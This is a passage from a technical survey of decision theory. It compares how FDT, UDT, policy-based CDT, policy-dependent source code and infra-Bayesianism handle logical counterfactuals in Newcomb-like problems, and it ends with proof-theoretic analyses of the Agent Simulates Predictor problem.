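The agent should cooperate whenever the opponent matches it more than 75% of the time, as in this case. But it gets this answer only if its graph has an arrow from A() to the opponent's act and a separate node for the random element. If it treats the opponent as independent, it defects.

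The other obstacle is working out how a change propagates. If A() returned something else, a program that copies A() 80% of the time would clearly behave differently. It is much less clear what would happen to a program that correlates with A() without calling it, or to an agent that relies on a rough model of A().

In a comment on William MacAskill's critique of FDT, Demski replies that CDT has a similar gap, because it also takes a graph as given. Demski suggests that the logical graph might be easier to learn in some cases. A robot that repeatedly plays against an exact simulation of itself would readily conclude that it controls the simulation, and might take much longer to discover that the two run on separate computers. Demski admits that this success would be something of an accident, because the robot would be applying methods designed for physical uncertainty to a logical question.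 Pearl's methods also provably work under stated conditions, and the robot's inference has no such guarantee.

### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

Setting the node to an output that the function does not return requires a logical counterfactual. Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, gives several reasons to worry about this requirement in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018).

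If FDT treated false suppositions as mathematicians do in proofs by contradiction, accepting whatever follows, it would conclude that two-boxing leads to an empty box and also to a full one. An agent might instead keep believing the axioms of arithmetic while supposing something they refute, but then its probabilities would be incoherent. It is also unclear what else the supposition changes. Suppose the function returns B on one problem and B′ on another. If it had returned A on the first, would it still have returned B′ on the second? If not, the agent may choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. Schwarz would rather have the agent suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses A, which is at least possible.

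MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, adds that the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 would differ from ours in much more than a calculator's output. The laws of nature rely on mathematics, so such a world might have no atoms and nothing of value.

A graph avoids most of this by stipulation. The agent recomputes the nodes downstream of the false statement instead of deriving consequences from it, and leaves everything else unchanged, including the laws of physics and its answers to other problems. The intervention is well defined, but only because the person who drew the graph has already decided what would change.

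In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek replies to the worry about coherence by distinguishing two senses of "not". An agent that supposes a contradiction uses "not" in a sense that allows a statement and its negation to both hold. A theorist describing the agent can keep the classical sense, under which the agent's probabilities still add up correctly. Kocurek also thinks the difficulty is rarer than it looks, because it arises only for agents that are certain which function they compute. People hardly ever are, though a program that can read its own source code might be.

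Kocurek doubts that one graph or one measure of similarity will capture what depends on what in every case, and suggests that artificial agents could learn which graphs lead to the best outcomes. But such an agent might avoid an option because its graph wrongly predicts disaster, and so never test that prediction, as with Benson-Tilsen's traders.

### Forgetting what lies downstream

Vivek Hebbar's *Operationalizing FDT*, posted on LessWrong in March 2026, takes up several of these questions, beginning with the intervention itself. In ordinary CDT, an agent can cut the arrows into its action's node and condition on the action, with or without first forgetting the values of all downstream nodes. Both procedures give the same result, because the action's effects lie in the future and the agent has not observed them yet. In a logical graph, the results can differ. In Parfit's hitchhiker, for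 example, the agent has already observed "I am in town", which is downstream of "my algorithm pays".

Hebbar therefore separates two choices, whether to cut the incoming arrows and whether to forget what is downstream. With a rescue worth 1,000 and a payment costing 1, the four combinations give these results:

| | Keep downstream observations | Forget downstream observations |
|---|---|---|
| Cut incoming arrows | refuse | pay |
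| Leave incoming arrows | refuse (this is EDT) | pay |

An agent that remembers it is in town compares 999 for paying with 1,000 for refusing. If it forgets, it compares 999 with 0. So an agent that hasn't committed in advance pays only if it forgets, whether or not it cuts the arrows.

The two rules that involve forgetting lead to different choices in the logical version of XOR blackmail. An agent that cuts the incoming arrows keeps its $10 bill, because burning it has no logical influence on dying, while an agent that leaves the arrows in place burns the bill. Leaving the arrows in place also makes an agent more inclined to cooperate with distant agents whose reasoning correlates with its own. Hebbar is unsure which rule is better.

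One of Hebbar's examples against relying on physical causes involves three identical simulations of a deterministic agent. Each copy can press a button at a cost of $1, and the agent gets $1,000 if at least two copies press. If the agent's function returns "press", all three copies press, for a net gain of $997. But a CDT agent reasons that its own press can't affect whether it wins, because the other two copies either both press, which is enough to win, or both refrain, which makes winning impossible. Pressing therefore seems to waste $1, so the agent doesn't press and gets nothing.

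In a variant, pressing is free but the agent loses $1 if exactly one copy presses. The CDT agent still refrains, to avoid a penalty that identical copies could never incur. Hebbar concedes that FDT also considers logically impossible situations, and says only that it seems to do so more reasonably.

Hebbar's agent never updates on its observations, because updating would double-count effects that the dependence relation already includes. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, an agent wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and can't tell the wakings apart. Suppose that at each waking it can bet on tails, winning $1 if it is right and losing L dollars if it is wrong. Under its prior, betting has an expected gain of ½ × 2 and an expected loss of ½ × L, so it should bet if L is below 2. An agent that treats being awake as evidence gives tails a probability of ⅔. If it also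 counts both bets after tails as effects of its decision, it counts the extra waking twice, once in the probability and once in the gain. It then calculates an expected gain of ⅔ × 2 and an expected loss of ⅓ × L, and bets whenever L is below 4.

EDT has the same problem, as does any theory that lets one decision cover several copies and also updates in this way. Hebbar's solution leaves the probabilities at their prior values. The agent is then allowed to change its beliefs because of a result it works out in its head, but not because of the same result on a calculator's display, which counts as an observation. Hebbar calls this boundary arbitrary and ugly.

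The agent also forgets only what is downstream of its choice. If counterfactual mugging uses a mathematical fact instead of a coin toss, that fact doesn't depend on what the agent does. The agent therefore remembers it and refuses to pay, unless it is also updateless about its own reasoning.

### Logical causality from conditional independence

These rules require a graph whose arrows point in the right direction. Hebbar thinks that some logical facts cause others, and that one can find the direction of causation using *conditional independence*, as with physical causes. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once an agent knows the third, learning one of the two gives it no further information about the other.

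Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the agent's body fails to carry out its function's output 1% of the time, and that the predictor forecasts the function with 99% accuracy. The act and the contents of the box are then correlated. But given that the function returns "one box", the box is 99% likely to be full whether or not the body carries out that output. A graph with arrows from the function to both the act and the box would produce this pattern.

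The trouble is that other arrows can produce it too. Suppose the agent gives its function a 50% chance of returning "one box". One graph has an arrow from the function to the box, and another has an arrow from the box to the function. Both fit the same joint probabilities, in which the function's output and the box match 99% of the time. They also both make the act independent of the box, given the function. But they disagree about interventions (ignoring the occasional slips of the body):

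| Arrow | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| From function to box | 990,000 | 11,000 |
| From box to function | 500,000 | 501,000 |

With the second graph, setting the function leaves the box 50% likely to be full, and the agent two-boxes. So these probabilities alone don't determine the agent's choice in Newcomb's problem.

Hebbar acknowledges that several graphs can fit one distribution, but argues that real causal graphs are very rich, so if one thing does not cause another, some further variable will probably reveal it. Suppose a mechanical fault sometimes empties the box regardless of the prediction. If the box influenced the function, the fault would be correlated with the function's output. If the agent finds no such correlation, it can rule out the second graph.

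However, it can't yet conclude that the function influences the box, because an unnoticed common cause would produce the same pattern. Setting the function would then leave the box unchanged, as in the smoking lesion. The standard way to rule this out is to require that the graph include the common causes that explain its correlations, which Barnett calls the sufficiency condition. An agent reasoning about mathematics would have to know that no earlier fact influences both its own output and the prediction, which is a strong assumption.

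Conditional independence is also visible only while the agent is uncertain. Once it knows what its function returns and what the box contains, both have probability 1 and no correlation is left to examine. Hebbar considers three ways to get a graph anyway:

- **A general world model.** An agent with limited computing power already needs joint probabilities for logical facts, so it could read the graph from those. It would also need some way to forget facts it knows, perhaps by returning to an earlier state or erasing certain arguments.
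- **A logical inductor.** The inductor supplies the probabilities, and an earlier stage of its computation supplies the ignorance.
- **Shared arguments.** Two facts are related if the shortest proof of both together is shorter than their two shortest proofs combined. Hebbar would extend this from proofs to heuristic arguments, since people often become confident of a claim without proving it.

Using an inductor requires choosing an intermediate stage. At a very early stage, its probabilities may not yet reflect that the predictor and the function match, and at a late stage they already reflect the function's output.

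Measuring shared arguments avoids this problem because it works even when the agent knows all the facts. For example, a proof of what the function returns and a proof of what a simulation of it returns might each take 10,000 lines, but only slightly more than 10,000 together. A commenter objected that this measure seems to allow only positive dependence, since having a proof of one fact never makes another harder to prove. A sound system also proves only what the function actually returns and what the box actually contains. The overlap between these proofs shows that the two facts are connected, but to make a decision, an agent also needs to know what would be in the box if its function returned the other answer.

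In Hebbar's final procedure, the agent starts with an intuitive guess at the graph, checks it against its conditional probabilities, and revises the graph until the two agree. Where the agent knows too much to check directly, it returns to a state of ignorance or compares arguments. Hebbar says that a proper formalisation would not need the initial guess. The check can rule out a graph that doesn't fit, but where several graphs fit, as in the table above, the agent still relies on intuition to choose which arrow to draw, and that choice determines how many boxes it takes.

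### When two processes compute the same function

The graph has to represent which algorithm a physical system runs, and MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. If the sign has its usual meaning, this calculator works out the sum and then negates it. If people in that country use the sign to mark positive numbers, it computes the same function as an ordinary calculator. Nothing in the machine determines which of these it is doing. MacAskill concludes that it is equally arbitrary whether a predictor runs the agent's algorithm, so FDT gives no definite advice even in Newcomb's problem.

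A commenter replied that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that their states and outputs correspond exactly, and that the theory needs nothing more. The reply works well for this example, because anyone who sees one display can work out the other, whatever the minus sign means. Similarly, a predictor's simulation could return "deux boîtes" where the agent returns "two boxes". A definition that requires "the same function" is too narrow, but Dai's logical consequences already covered subroutines whose output the agent's output only constrains.

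MacAskill's other example is harder to answer. On most accounts of computation, a physical process runs an algorithm if some mapping connects its physical states to the algorithm's states, and there are usually many such mappings. Under one of them, some process in the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm. Supposing a different output from the algorithm would then mean supposing a different economy as well as a different prediction. Demski agreed that this is one of the main obstacles and that a successful account must avoid it.

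Demski also argued that other views, such as the view that whether a creature suffers depends on the computations in its brain, need a fact about which computation is running. That gives some people a reason to hope for a solution, but doesn't supply one. Perhaps one could exclude any mapping that nobody could write down without already knowing the output, because it would be useless for prediction. What depends on a decision would then vary with what the agent can compute. Demski is willing to treat logical counterfactuals as subjective in some way like this, as many people already treat probabilities.

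Another objection is that small differences may end the dependence abruptly. MacAskill describes a physical process, like the lesion, that causes both one-boxing and money in the box. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends two-boxing. But suppose another agent inspects the process, infers what the chooser will do, and fills the box accordingly. FDT then seems to recommend one-boxing. A series of cases with increasingly sophisticated intermediaries connects these two, and somewhere in the series a tiny change must reverse FDT's recommendation.

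Several commenters replied that every theory that maximises something has such jumps. For example, if one hotel's price gradually rises past another's, a traveller will switch hotels at some point. This is true, but the traveller is nearly indifferent at that point, whereas all-or-nothing dependence makes the expected payoffs themselves jump. With a predictor that is 99% accurate, losing the dependence turns a $979,000 advantage for one-boxing into a $1,000 advantage for two-boxing.

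The defence therefore works only if dependence comes in degrees. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model of the agent weakens the dependence without eliminating it, as with the opponent that matches the agent 80% of the time. But their definition in terms of computing the same function does not determine how strong the dependence is. If a twin's program differs from the agent's only in how it would play some game that neither will ever encounter, the two strictly compute different functions, though the difference is irrelevant here.

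Comparing only the two players' outputs in the present game would count too many opponents as dependent on the agent. An opponent that always cooperates gives the same output as an agent that cooperates. If the agent took this as dependence, it would expect the opponent to defect if it defected, so it would cooperate and get 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Kocurek mentions that some purposes may call for a finer notion of algorithm than a list of inputs and outputs. That would distinguish the agent from the unconditional cooperator, but it could also distinguish it from a twin with slightly different code.

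How far the dependence extends also matters when a predictor uses cruder evidence. MacAskill imagines a predictor that knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. This predictor isn't running anyone's algorithm, so FDT seems to recommend two-boxing, although one-boxing in Newcomb's problem was a main motivation for the theory. Several commenters were happy with that recommendation, since giving up the $1,000 doesn't change anyone's nationality.

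Demski thought some dependence might remain. Perhaps 10% of Scots, including the agent, read a fairy tale in childhood that shapes how they reason about such choices. Supposing that the agent chose differently would then mean supposing that those other readers did too. If the predictor fills the box with a probability equal to the share of Scots who one-box, a shift of 10 percentage points is worth $100,000, and the agent should leave the $1,000. But if the predictor only checks what most Scots do, and the readers are too few to change the majority, the agent should take both boxes.

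## Supposing a different program or policy

Schwarz suggests that the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem" instead of supposing a mathematical falsehood. This is a *centred* proposition, one about the agent's own place in the world, and it could easily be true, since some possible agents choose A. Some of them don't follow FDT, but Schwarz doesn't see why that matters. The supposition becomes impossible only if the agent also holds fixed that it follows FDT, and Schwarz found no argument for doing so.

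Different suppositions can lead to different advice. In a case Schwarz calls Procreation, an agent knows that having children would make its life miserable, but it prefers a miserable life to not existing. It believes that its father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the father would probably have had none and the agent would not exist, so FDT tells the agent to have children. An agent that supposes only that it is itself the kind of agent that has no children can hold its father's choice fixed and stay childless.

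When the other player is a twin, the narrower supposition "I am the kind of agent who cooperates" may leave out too much, because it concerns only one player. Whether the twin would cooperate too depends on whether the agent holds fixed that they are twins or holds fixed what the twin does. Barnett answers this by separating two readings of "the agent's decision function could have returned something else". If the winning number in a lottery was 7, the number 7 could not have been even, but the winning number could have been, because another number could have won. Similarly, the function the agent actually uses could not have returned anything else, but the agent could have used another function. Barnett thinks that people who cooperate with a twin hold fixed that both players use the same function, whichever it is.

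### Giving up counterfactuals

In 2020 the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed two ways to do without logical counterfactuals. She explained the appeal of logical counterfactuals with the example of a robot that learns that its source code is A. The robot takes action X, though it feels free to take Y. Later it simulates A and finds that A returns X. To keep believing that it could have taken Y, the robot seems to need a world in which A returns Y, but no such world is possible.

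One option is to deny there is any fact about what would have happened. Before the robot acts, it doesn't know what it will do, so it can consider implications such as "if I take X, then Q follows" and choose the action with the highest guaranteed expected payoff. Slepnev's proof-based agent works roughly this way. Once the robot knows it took X, every implication that starts from "I took Y", where Y is a different action, is true simply because its premise is false, so none of them is useful.

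These implications therefore help only a reasoner who doesn't yet know the choice. An observer with more computing power, who already knows what the robot will do, can't use them to judge whether it chose well. Taylor considered this relativism the approach's main weakness. The agent is also vulnerable to spurious proofs, and because it updates on what it has seen, it refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging.

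Demski replied that conditional beliefs would express this view better than implications do. Defining conditional probability in the usual way, as one probability divided by another, does not avoid the Troll Bridge problem. Demski prefers to treat conditional probability as basic, and believes an agent that does so can avoid both Troll Bridge and the five-and-ten problem. But the agent's other probabilities would then no longer determine its conditional ones, so the proposal needs another account of what the conditional ones should be.

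### Letting the source code vary

Taylor came to prefer a different approach, *policy-dependent source code*. Any given source code implements only one policy. If the robot had taken Y after reading its code, it would have had a different policy and therefore different code, say B, and it would have read B. On this account, the mistake in the robot's puzzle is to change the action but keep the observation "my code is A", which the robot would not have made.

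In this approach, what an agent observes depends on its whole policy, including what it would do later. Most models of an agent and its environment assume that an observation depends only on earlier actions, and Taylor accepted that problems are harder to analyse without this assumption. The approach suits an updateless agent because it varies whole policies. Taylor wanted the agent to ignore only its observations and to use everything it works out by reasoning.

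Varying the code would also block ordinary spurious proofs. When Taylor's agent considers taking the $10 in the five-and-ten problem, it supposes that its code is not A, so a proof that A returns 5 doesn't settle what it would get. Taylor concluded that the agent needs no chicken rule. Troll Bridge could still be a problem, depending on which code the agent imagines. If it imagines its own program with the crude exception "cross this bridge" added, the troll might treat that as a dumb reason for crossing.

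Demski objected that this may only move the inconsistency further back. If the programmers wrote A, a world in which the robot runs B conflicts with the process that produced it. Taylor replied that a robot that reads B should expect to learn that its programmers wrote B, and that something before that was different too. The differences eventually trace back to something that could have been otherwise, such as a random event, the initial conditions, the laws of physics, or which robot in the world this one is. She admitted that the theory wasn't worked out, but she saw no contradiction in it, whereas logical counterfactuals start from a contradiction.

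This answers the charge of inconsistency but leads to a different problem, which Demski raised next. A world with a different program may also have different payoffs. Suppose an agent has often chosen between left, which has always given 10, and right, which gives 5. To evaluate right, it has to imagine a program that goes right despite this experience. Perhaps such programs exist mainly in worlds where right sometimes gives 100. If q is the probability that it does, the expected value of right is 100q + 5(1 − q) = 5 + 95q, so the agent goes right if q is above about 0.053, and gets 5.

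The agent might never learn to stop going right. Demski imagined programs with built-in exceptions, such as "go right if you have done so on at most one turn in N". If a tenth of the worlds containing such programs are extremely lucky, then by about N = 10 the agent will find an exception that seems worth copying. It will then keep going right on about a tenth of its turns, because going left would show that it isn't in the lucky world. Demski admitted that this argument was loose.

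Taylor answered that a logical counterfactual is stranger still. If a supposed maximiser goes right, either going right maximises its payoff, it is maximising something else, or it isn't a maximiser. Supposing that the same maximising program returned "right" means accepting the first of these, which is the hardest to believe. She also expected her approach to have a lot in common with EDT. Demski's argument is stronger, because an agent needs the payoffs it would actually get, however natural or strange the supposition that leads to them. An agent that intervenes on a graph supposes something impossible about its function, but it can still value right at 5.

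A commenter proposed changing the code as little as possible, by having the agent imagine that its code is A′, which is exactly like A except that it returns Y in this situation. Taylor accepted this as one version of her idea, and it would keep the value of right at 5. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor that had read the agent's code would have read A′ and filled the box. But Nesov's agent2(), an equivalent program with different code, would not change, so the agent would two-box in world2(). To change agent2() as well, the agent must already know that the two programs are equivalent and have a reason to keep that fact fixed.

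### A policy with physical causes and effects

Barnett's dissertation, written at Oxford in 2018, proposes *policy-based causal decision theory*. It adds a variable called POLICY to an ordinary causal graph. The variable's values are propositions of the form "be the kind of agent that takes action a in this problem", written π_a here. The agent takes the action that maximises

EU(a) = Σ_o P(o | do(POLICY = π_a)) × U(o)

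where o is an outcome. This looks like the formula for FDT, but POLICY is a physical thing and every arrow is causal. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from POLICY to both the act and the prediction, so the agent one-boxes. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion influences POLICY but not the other way round, so the agent smokes.

Barnett then has to say which physical thing POLICY is. In a deterministic universe, the initial state determines every later choice, and the philosopher Hilary Greaves pointed out that POLICY might be that initial state. An agent that supposed a different initial state would be supposing changes to almost everything. Barnett instead chooses the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For a program, this is its original source code, even if that is pseudocode on a napkin. The programmers are outside the agent's control,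 so the supposition does not extend to earlier events the way it does in Taylor's proposal.

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an updateless CDT agent would pay a blackmailer who holds an old copy of its source code. Barnett replies that POLICY is the original source code, from which the copy was made. A policy of refusing would also have been in the copy, and the blackmailer would not have released the virus, so the updateless agent would refuse. An ordinary CDT agent gives the threat a fixed probability p. It expects to lose $100 million × p if it would pay and $150 million × p if it binds itself to refuse, so it doesn't bind itself.

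The location of POLICY also determines when twins cooperate. Barnett imagines two students who each build one player for the twin prisoner's dilemma:

- **A shared algorithm.** A professor writes a complete decision algorithm on a whiteboard, and both students implement it faithfully. The writing on the whiteboard is POLICY for both players, so the agent cooperates.
- **A shared instruction.** The professor writes only "Design an agent employing your favourite decision theory". The students, working separately, happen to produce the same algorithm. Each player's design is a separate cause, so the agent defects.

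FDT recommends cooperating in both cases. Barnett thinks that calling the players copies doesn't fully describe the case unless we also say how they came to match, and can add that the students might have written different algorithms. But they wrote the same one, and with the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 1 when both could have had 2. Barnett's theory avoids logical falsehoods by ignoring any dependence that has no causal history, so it would ignore an agent2() whose author had never seen the agent's code.

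Evaluating policies also requires deciding how much a policy covers. In an example that Barnett developed from a suggestion by Greaves, a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. Anyone who preregistered last year gets $100 off, and the agent assigns probability p to having preregistered. The expected gain from signing up, in dollars, is 50p − 50(1 − p) = 100p − 50, so the agent should sign up if p is above ½. The best complete plan is to preregister and then sign up, for a gain of $50. An agent that ranked complete plans and assumed it had followed the best one would sign up even if it had almost certainly not preregistered.

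Barnett avoids this by counting two policies as different only if they differ in the act the agent is now choosing. The justification is that an agent that is really unsure whether it preregistered already treats the preregistration as independent of its policy. This gives the sensible answer, but it relies on the problem's description to settle what the policy controls.

### Making the environment respond to the policy

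Vanessa Kosoy developed *infra-Bayesianism* with Alex Appel, and it approaches these problems through learning. Kosoy explained on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that a Bayesian agent's hypotheses must be simpler than the agent itself, so none of them can fully describe a world that contains a predictor of the agent. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave part of the world unspecified. In its simplest form, it is a set of probability distributions, and the agent ranks policies by their expected payoff under the worst distribution in the set.

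The LessWrong post *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* defines a Newcombian problem as a function ν together with a score for each possible history. The function takes a policy and the observations so far and returns probabilities for the next observation. For Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, ν returns $1,000,000 for the one-boxing policy and $1,000 for the two-boxing policy.

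Learning agents usually have hypotheses about how the world responds to their actions, not to their policies. The post therefore converts ν into a hypothesis in which the predictor has already settled on a prediction that the agent doesn't know. If the agent acts against the prediction, the hypothesis treats this as a contradiction. Kosoy originally gave such cases an infinite payoff, which has the same effect, because a case with an infinite payoff is never the worst one:

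| | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 1,000,000 | contradiction (∞) | 1,000,000 |
| Two-box | contradiction (∞) | 1,000 | 1,000 |

An infra-Bayesian agent one-boxes, as an EDT agent would if it were certain the predictor was accurate. Unlike an EDT agent, it also pays in counterfactual mugging and refuses to pay in XOR blackmail.

The method fails when a prediction is never tested. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the prediction is about what the agent would do on seeing the second box full. An agent might have the policy of one-boxing if it sees that box full and two-boxing if it sees it empty. In the worst case, the predictor wrongly expects this agent to two-box on seeing a full box, so it leaves the box empty. The agent then gets $1,000, and the prediction is never tested. The agent's worst case is $1,000 whatever it would do on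 seeing a full box, so it has no reason to prefer one-boxing there, although that policy gets $1,000,000 under ν.

This problem lacks a property that the post calls *pseudocausality*. A problem has this property if every policy worse than the best one can lead to a situation where the two policies choose differently. Random errors can restore the right answer when the agent plays many times. Suppose the second box is full 1% of the time even when the predictor expects two-boxing. An agent that one-boxes on seeing it full then has a 1% chance per round of contradicting a false prediction. The probability that such predictions go uncontradicted for 500 rounds is 0.99^500, which is less than 1%. In a single round, the random errors give the agent no reason to prefer one-boxing.

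Kosoy suggested on AXRP that pseudocausality might be a good enough standard of fairness, since it excludes problems that punish an agent for what it would do in situations with zero probability. Yudkowsky and Soares count a problem as fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's actual and counterfactual behaviour in it. The transparent Newcomb problem is fair by their standard, and all three updateless theories in the earlier comparison handled it correctly.

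Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor. The transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects one-boxing. The agent's policy is a probability p of one-boxing. A predictor with accuracy α reads this policy and predicts one-boxing with probability

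p(2α − 1) + 0.5(2 − 2α)

If α is 1, this equals p. If α is 0.5, it equals ½ for every policy. The expected payoff is ten times this probability, plus 1 − p from the transparent box, which comes to

11 − 10α + p(20α − 11)

One-boxing therefore lowers the payoff if α is below 0.55 and raises it if α is above 0.55. At exactly 0.55, every one-boxing rate earns $5.50. The researchers varied α from 0.5 to 1 and averaged the results over 1,000 episodes. The agent chose the best policy, never one-boxing when α was below 0.55 and always one-boxing when it was above.

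This confirms that the implementation works, but the agent did not have to discover that the prediction depended on its policy. Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, and note that it had nothing to learn. Any program that maximised the same formula over p would have made the same choices. If the researchers had instead specified a fixed probability r that the predictor expects one-boxing, the same agent would have maximised 10r + 1 − p and two-boxed.

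### What the problem statement has to supply

These proposals replace an impossible supposition with a possible one, but someone still has to specify how the world responds to it. Suppose the agent in Nesov's world2() in fact two-boxes. Two versions of ν then fit what happens:

| | One-boxing policy | Two-boxing policy |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction varies with the policy | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Prediction is fixed | 0 | 1,000 |

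They differ only about the policy the agent doesn't have. Choosing between them is the same as choosing between world2() and world_fixed(), and ambient control was meant to make that choice by inference from the programs. Barnett's theory leaves the choice to whoever draws the causal graph, though that person can at least investigate how the predictor got its information. In Taylor's theory, the choice depends on the agent's beliefs about which programs go with which worlds. Taylor thought that UDT made sense for problems already in the form "this policy leads to these consequences", and that the difficulties began with problems in any other form.

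Kosoy replies that an agent can learn how the world responds by facing the same problem repeatedly. It needs no causal diagram, and since it never sees a prediction fail, its experience always fits the hypothesis that contains an accurate predictor. This is an advantage over relying on a hand-drawn graph. But Kosoy's result assumes that the agent already considers this hypothesis, and it concerns long-run payoffs. An agent that always two-boxes sees the same thing under both versions of ν, so it has to try one-boxing to tell them apart. It can't make that comparison in a problem that occurs only once.

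Kosoy also described an agent that treats a computer as part of its environment and runs programs on it, so it can learn mathematical facts as it learns other facts. The agent might learn that a program such as agent2() predicts its choices, which would come closer to what Nesov wanted. However, it would have to treat the program's output as a prediction that varies with its policy. If it ran agent2(), got the answer 2 and took that as settled, it would be reasoning about world_fixed().

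## Agent Simulates Predictor

Gary Drescher raised the *Agent Simulates Predictor* (ASP) problem in 2010 on a mailing list about decision theory. It is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is accurate but has much less computing power than the agent. The predictor relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power, rather than a detailed simulation of the agent. The agent knows the predictor's program and can run it to the end before choosing.

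Suppose the agent uses UDT. It can run the predictor to work out whether the opaque box is full, and it then stops treating the prediction as dependent on its decision. Two-boxing then pays $1,000 more either way, so the agent takes both boxes. The predictor can follow this argument without running the agent, because the argument doesn't depend on what the prediction is. So it predicts two-boxing and leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A much simpler program that always takes one box would get $1,000,000 from the same predictor.

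Slepnev turned this into a formal problem in 2011. His agent searches all proofs up to some length M and takes the action with the highest payoff it has proved. The predictor searches only up to a much smaller length N, but it has an extra axiom, which states that the agent's proof system is consistent. It can reason as follows:

1. The agent has enough steps to run the predictor, so it will prove that the opaque box holds some amount X.
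2. It will therefore prove that one-boxing pays X and two-boxing pays X + 1,000.
3. It would one-box only if it also found a proof that one-boxing pays more than X + 1,000. Its system would then prove two payoffs for an action that it could also prove the agent takes, so the system would be inconsistent.
4. The system is consistent, so the agent two-boxes.

This proof is short because it never calculates X. The predictor finds it and leaves the box empty, which makes X zero.

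The problem is consistent, because the predictor is right about the agent's choice. One commenter thought it contradicted itself, because we assume that the predictor foresees the agent's choice when we work out what the predictor does, but we assume that the prediction would be the same whatever the agent chose when we work out what the agent does. The commenter had noticed an oddity in the agent's calculation, which evaluates one-boxing by imagining that an accurate predictor has made a mistake. A CDT agent facing its twin does something similar when it gives weight to an outcome in which identical programs act differently.

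Another participant said the predictor might as well be a rock with "two-boxing" written on it, since its output doesn't depend on the agent's decision. A reply posted 13 years later pointed out that the predictor reaches its answer by reasoning about the agent. The predictor expects two-boxing because a UDT agent takes account of whatever it can compute, including the prediction. Unlike a rock, which would show every agent the same words, this predictor would fill the box for a program it could prove would one-box.

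The predictor isn't accurate about every program. An agent with enough computing power could run the predictor and do the opposite of what it predicts. The predictor is right about the UDT agent because a short argument establishes what that agent will do.

### Stronger axioms and longer proofs

Patrick LaVictoire worked out a pair of cases that separate the advantage of searching longer proofs from the advantage of using a stronger proof system. One party searches proofs of any length in PA. The other searches proofs in ZFC, but only up to some large length N. ZFC is stronger because it proves that PA is sound, while PA cannot prove even that ZFC is consistent. Whether the agent gets the million depends on which of the two advantages it has.

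Both cases use the same lemma. Let B() be a program that returns 1 or 2, and suppose that ZFC has a short proof that B() stops within some fixed number of steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof that B()=1 if and only if PA proves "B()=1". The proof has two halves:

- If PA proves "B()=1", then B()=1, because ZFC proves that PA is sound.
- If B()=1, then PA proves it, because B() stops and PA can record its run step by step.

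"Short" here means roughly proportional to the number of digits in N. If N is 10^100, it has 101 digits, and a proof a million times longer than that is still far shorter than N. PA's record of the run may be enormous, because it must describe the program's memory at every step, but ZFC only has to prove that such a record exists. The lemma works the same way for the output 2.

### When the agent trusts the predictor

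The agent does well in the case where it has the stronger axioms and the predictor has the longer proofs. Let A() be the agent's choice, with 1 for taking one box and 2 for taking both, and let Ω() be the prediction.

The predictor searches the proofs of PA until it finds one that A()=1 or that A()=2. It fills the box if the proof is of one-boxing. The agent searches ZFC proofs up to length N for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000. It then repeats the search for $1,000,000, for $1,000 and for nothing. As soon as it finds a proof, it takes the action in question, and if it never finds one, it two-boxes. The payoffs then follow:

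1. The agent's search has a limit, so the lemma applies to A(). ZFC has short proofs that PA proves whatever A() returns.
2. Suppose A()=1. PA proves this and, being sound, doesn't prove A()=2, so the predictor fills the box. ZFC therefore has a short proof that A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000.
3. Suppose A()=2. The predictor finds a proof of that and leaves the box empty. So ZFC has a short proof that A()=2 implies U()=1,000.
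4. The agent finds no proof that an action pays more than this. If it found one, it would take that action, and ZFC would prove two different payoffs for an action that it also proved the agent takes. That can't happen if ZFC is consistent.
5. The first proof the agent finds is therefore that one-boxing pays $1,000,000, and it takes one box. PA can record the agent's run, so the predictor finds a proof of one-boxing and fills the box.

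The agent gets the million without learning the prediction in advance. It knows only that the prediction will match its choice. To make its prediction, the predictor may have to write out a record of the agent's whole search, which is far too long for the agent to reproduce.

### When the agent simulates the predictor

LaVictoire then swaps the two proof searches. The predictor now searches ZFC proofs up to length N. It fills the box if it finds a proof that A()=1, and leaves it empty if it finds a proof that A()=2 or finds no proof of either. The agent looks for the same payoffs in the same order as before, but searches all the proofs of PA, which requires a halting oracle.

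ZFC can prove what this agent will do by considering both possible predictions:

1. The predictor's search has a limit, so the lemma now applies to Ω(). ZFC has short proofs that PA proves whatever Ω() returns.
2. Suppose Ω()=1, so the box is full. PA proves this, and so proves that A()=2 implies U()=1,001,000. It doesn't prove that A()=1 implies U()=1,001,000. If it did, the agent could one-box because of that proof and get only $1,000,000, so PA would have proved something false. The agent therefore two-boxes.
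3. Suppose Ω()=2, so the box is empty. PA proves this, and so proves that A()=2 implies U()=1,000 and that A()=1 implies U()=0. It proves no higher payoff for either action, because the agent would act on that proof and make it false. The agent therefore two-boxes.
4. So A()=2 whichever prediction the predictor makes.

This argument uses the soundness of PA, which ZFC can prove, and it is short enough for the predictor to find. ZFC is consistent, so the predictor finds no proof of one-boxing and leaves the box empty. The agent proves that the box is empty, takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

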